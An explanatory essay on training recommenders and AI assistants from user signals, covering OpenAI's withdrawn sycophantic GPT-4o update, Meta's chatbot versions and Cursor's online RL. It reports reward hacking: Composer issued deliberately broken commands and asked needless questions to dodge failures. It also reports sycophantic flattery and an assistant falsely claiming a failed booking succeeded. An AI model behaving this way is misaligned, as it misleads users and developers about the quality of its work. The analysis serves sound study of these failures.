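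The researchers also consider whether the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity content. The shift in recommendations does not rule this out, because recommendations would also shift if the clips had changed users' tastes. The size of the effect also calls for caution. If it came entirely from the people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use must have nearly doubled, which is a lot to attribute to one short clip. The randomised comparison is still strong evidence that the campaign increased the viewing it was meant to reduce.

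Choosing surrogates is difficult for a company because people's behaviour in week one is a response to a recommender that will soon change. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the open problems. Keeping the two groups' training data separate would let each version learn only from its own users, but the version the company finally launches will learn from all users and may behave differently again.

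### Returning out of habit

Luo and colleagues interpret the extra viewing as a sign that the videos better matched what users really wanted. The platform had presented late-night viewing as a habit people would be better off without. The usage data are consistent with either view, since someone may keep watching at three in the morning for weeks because she loves the videos or because she can't stop.

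A long experiment can expose misleading titles and bad search results, because people who feel cheated eventually leave. But retention is also behaviour, so it does not reveal which habits people regret but keep. If Cristianini's two viewers are both still watching five episodes a night after six months, they get the same score, and a perfect surrogate would only have predicted that score sooner. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people returned to a service out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. People may also return to be flattered. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later withdrew had done better in the company's A/B tests. In Bakhshi and colleagues' data, whether someone said a video had been worth their time did not help predict whether they would return the next day. An answer about one video is weak evidence, but this result does not support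 the idea that return visits measure time well spent.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes using outside surveys to measure how many users regret their time on a platform or feel that they have lost control of it. This check does not depend on behaviour, but changes in ranking seldom move survey answers by much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, effects on broad measures such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual formula, reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Answers to narrow questions change more readily than answers to broad ones, so a question about regretting last night's viewing may work better than one about satisfaction with life.

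Even so, most single changes will have effects too small for such a survey to detect. Many platforms already withhold all new features from a random group of users for six to twelve months, to find out whether the year's work has brought people back more often. The survey would be better used in that comparison, because the combined effect of the features should be easier to detect.

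## Developers' reports on training assistants from user behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had done well in the company's A/B tests, and much of what outsiders know about why it failed comes from OpenAI itself. Meta and the code editor company Cursor have since published accounts of training their own assistants on user behaviour. These developers could see the rewards, training data and internal tests, so they can describe how a failure happened in far more detail than an outside auditor could.

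Developers' accounts are weaker evidence about outcomes. A company chooses which failures to describe and which figures to release, and it usually publishes after fixing the problem. It also seldom runs the experiment that would establish a cause. To test whether a particular reward made an assistant flatter people, a developer would have to train the same model with and without that reward and change nothing else. OpenAI's published diagnosis does not rest on such a comparison.

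### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. It then writes its own answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

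The update then went through the company's usual checks. Automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' unease.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account broadly agrees with OpenAI's, but adds that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to this version every day, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had written only that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on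 testing. If the employees are right, the warning before launch was clearer than the company's account suggests.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including the new reward, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

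Testing each change separately could miss the problem. In an invented example, a candid answer about a bad business plan starts with a reward 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, so training will favour it.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the employees who investigated were more definite, concluding that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI added in April was probably not the only cause. The late-March version that the company restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

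GPT-4o had been learning from another user signal. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and it did this millions of times a day. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report in which people who worked on the model say that OpenAI trained it heavily on these choices. Early versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and pick one. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

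This history helps explain why the A/B tests did not reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI judged new versions partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' choices between pairs of answers, and had trained the model to do well on both. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it during the test. Daily return visits were a separate measure, but they also favoured the sycophantic version.

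Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that vocal users complained at once. One of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Public complaints may have revealed what individual ratings had not because a person may take praise for her own plan as sincere, but will recognise the pattern when she sees the same praise for a soggy cereal cafe. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the March version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

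OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. The most important promise was that behavioural problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Without that rule, another test would have helped only if managers were willing to act on its results despite favourable user data. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that a single default personality cannot suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users.

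### What OpenAI now says it optimises for

That August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracked whether people returned each day, week or month, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

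Counting return visits avoids a fault of measuring time spent, which makes a slow or rambling assistant look better than a quick one. But the April update had raised return visits too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes heavy use a doubtful sign of benefit, though it does not show that use caused harm, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, but such cases can't show how often the assistant was the cause.

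GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian trade-press article from October 2026, reports that the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. The agreement between the two kinds of measurement makes these large improvements more credible.

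Many users disliked the result. Low quotes one who said the upgrade had "killed off" someone they had come to regard as a friend, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Their protest is unusually forceful explicit feedback, but it still doesn't show whether the model was good for them. Some may have lost a source of real comfort and others a harmful habit, and both groups would complain.

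OpenAI soon came under commercial pressure to rely on user signals again. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that training on such signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing, and the company says it has adjusted training so that user feedback does not become too powerful, Low reports. It has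 not published how much weight it gives each signal, so outsiders can't judge how far the balance has changed.

### Meta's fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that Meta's users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to raise two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days or other periods in which a user engages, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all.

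The team needed both measures because depth can rise when people leave. Suppose 50 users each send 20 messages a week and another 50 each send two, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, the average among those who remain is 14. Breadth has fallen and depth has risen by 27 per cent, although nobody is chatting more.

The team could measure engagement only after people had used a new model for a while, so it trained reward models as proxies. The main ones learned from paid annotators, who read two replies and chose the more engaging one. The team fitted the scores to these choices with the noisy-rational model, setting β to 1. Smaller models predicted what real users would do after a reply, such as press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, usually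 with a tenth of users in each group.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. Version 14, for example, raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8 per cent and its depth by 11.2 per cent. The exception was version 12, which raised breadth by only 0.05 per cent and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent.

Before release, the team had compared version 12 with its predecessor by giving both the same prompts and counting how often a reward model scored the new reply higher. On conversations from real users, version 12 won 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas successful versions typically won 50 to 65 per cent. On conversations from internal testing, it won only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the reward model, exploiting peculiarities of that model's data instead of making replies more engaging. They now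 aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent, keep it below 65, and treat a large gap between the win rates on the two kinds of conversation as a warning.

Their diagnosis fits the overoptimisation curves from controlled experiments. The 65 per cent limit has less support, because it rests on one failure among eight releases. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within it and did well, but the team had also changed its annotator instructions and training data to reduce emojis, which had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Emojis alone probably don't explain the failure, since version 11 raised depth by 18.2 per cent despite using more of them.

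The emoji problem also shows that developers can easily blame the wrong part of a system. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so extra emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

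Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5 per cent of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2 per cent of those in October's, where guessing would give 50. Adding October's data to its training raised the October figure to 72.1 per cent. In a separate A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version gave 10.6 per cent more depth than training on older prompts. Both results support renewing the data often, as does the theory of overoptimisation.

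### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations agreed well with the annotators' preferences in a small study. Nevertheless, Nie and colleagues decided that they were unsuitable as direct rewards, after finding four biases:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
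- Users tend to press thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- Users' ratings reflect how the conversation has gone so far, so the predictor gives too much weight to their earlier mood.

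A user's rating partly reflects the rest of the conversation, but training treats it as a rating of the latest reply. An assistant that maximised predicted ratings might therefore learn to avoid questions, pay compliments or turn a conversation towards romance. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would only strengthen the predictor's association of these behaviours with high ratings.

The team did keep two of the predictors, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to help choose training examples. Existing models write several replies to a prompt, the predictors' scores are used to rank them, and the new model learns to imitate the best one if it is good enough. This limits the damage the predictors can do, because an existing model was already fairly likely to write the winning reply. If the scores are used to choose among ten replies from one model, the KL divergence from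 that model is about 1.4. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can keep moving the model towards whatever scores highest.

The compromise reduces the effect of the biases but does not remove the biases themselves. A user may continue a conversation because the last reply was wrong, and the predictor will count that as a success. Scores from the user-signal models also rose from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently gave no warning of the version that failed.

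All of this concerns how well a proxy predicted engagement, Meta's chosen goal, and is little evidence of whether users benefited. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8, which is some evidence of better service. But the share with a positive tone also rose, from about 45 to 60 per cent over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and none of the main characteristics they tracked would distinguish warmth from flattery. The update OpenAI withdrew also led people to return, so a similar one could have passed Meta's A/B tests.

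### Cursor's suggestions and edits

Programmers have better evidence for judging an assistant because they can run the code it writes. Cursor trains two products, Tab and Composer, on programmers' reactions. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that reads files and runs commands to carry out larger tasks.

Tab's reward has to take account of the distraction that a bad suggestion causes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

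expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The designers chose that threshold, which expresses their judgement of how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor releases a new version of Tab and collects the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30 per cent, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. The improvement was fewer interruptions, which benefits users even if the accepted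 code was no better.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for training Composer, which produced a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report A/B tests in which the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. They give no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which might account for some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

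Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which was one of two ways it found to score well without doing better work. Its developers had originally discarded any training example in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task only one time in five, and that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken command effectively scores 0 because the example is discarded. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures, so that issuing one scores −1 and is worse than an honest attempt.

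Next, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. By contrast, the service in the late-night viewing example asked only when the answer was likely to be worth more than the interruption. Jackson and colleagues changed Composer's reward to stabilise the rate of edits, but did not say exactly how.

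Meta's ratings, by contrast, would have trained an assistant to ask fewer clarifying questions, because users seldom rewarded them. Neither company set out to encourage or discourage questions. These effects came from details of how each system assigned credit to a turn in the conversation.

### Do real users make exploits easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that such exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, which alerts developers to the exploit.

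Cursor's examples give this only partial support. The developers say they caught the needless questions by monitoring, presumably by seeing the rate of edits fall. They don't say how they discovered the broken commands. They don't report that user complaints revealed either problem, although complaints may have helped. They correctly write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether it does is the question at issue.

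Feedback from real users helps most when an exploit harms them immediately and visibly. A programmer will notice an agent that keeps asking questions and never edits anything, but she may miss a security flaw, and she may keep an edit because she never read it. Similarly, the simulated users who rewarded an assistant for claiming that a failed booking had succeeded could not see the failure. Users may notice flattery but like it.

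| | ChatGPT | Meta's characters | Cursor's Tab and Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When feedback arrives | Immediately, from ratings and choices between answers | Within ten minutes for continued conversations, seven days for A/B tests | At once for Tab, within an hour for most Composer edits |
| How users can check the result | Often only by acting on the advice | Mostly by whether they enjoyed the conversation | By reading and running the code, though some faults appear later |
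| Who or what revealed the failure | Expert testers before release, then users in public | An A/B test of engagement | Staff monitoring, for the needless questions |

A designer should care more about what users have been able to find out before they react than about how quickly they react. Fast feedback did not protect ChatGPT's users. Someone who asks how to confront her boss can press thumbs-up within seconds, but she does so before she has talked to her boss. A programmer can often test an edit before deciding whether to keep it, so her decision contains some evidence about whether the edit works.

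As coding agents' tasks grow longer, Jackson and colleagues expect the agents to work for hours before a user responds, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. But one judgement on hours of work gives little indication of which step went wrong. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a partial solution for a later model. One failed command among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so the training process inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. It then adjusts the model, for that turn only, towards what it would have done with the hint. The method can correct an error that no user noticed, if the developers can find it and describe what the agent should have known.
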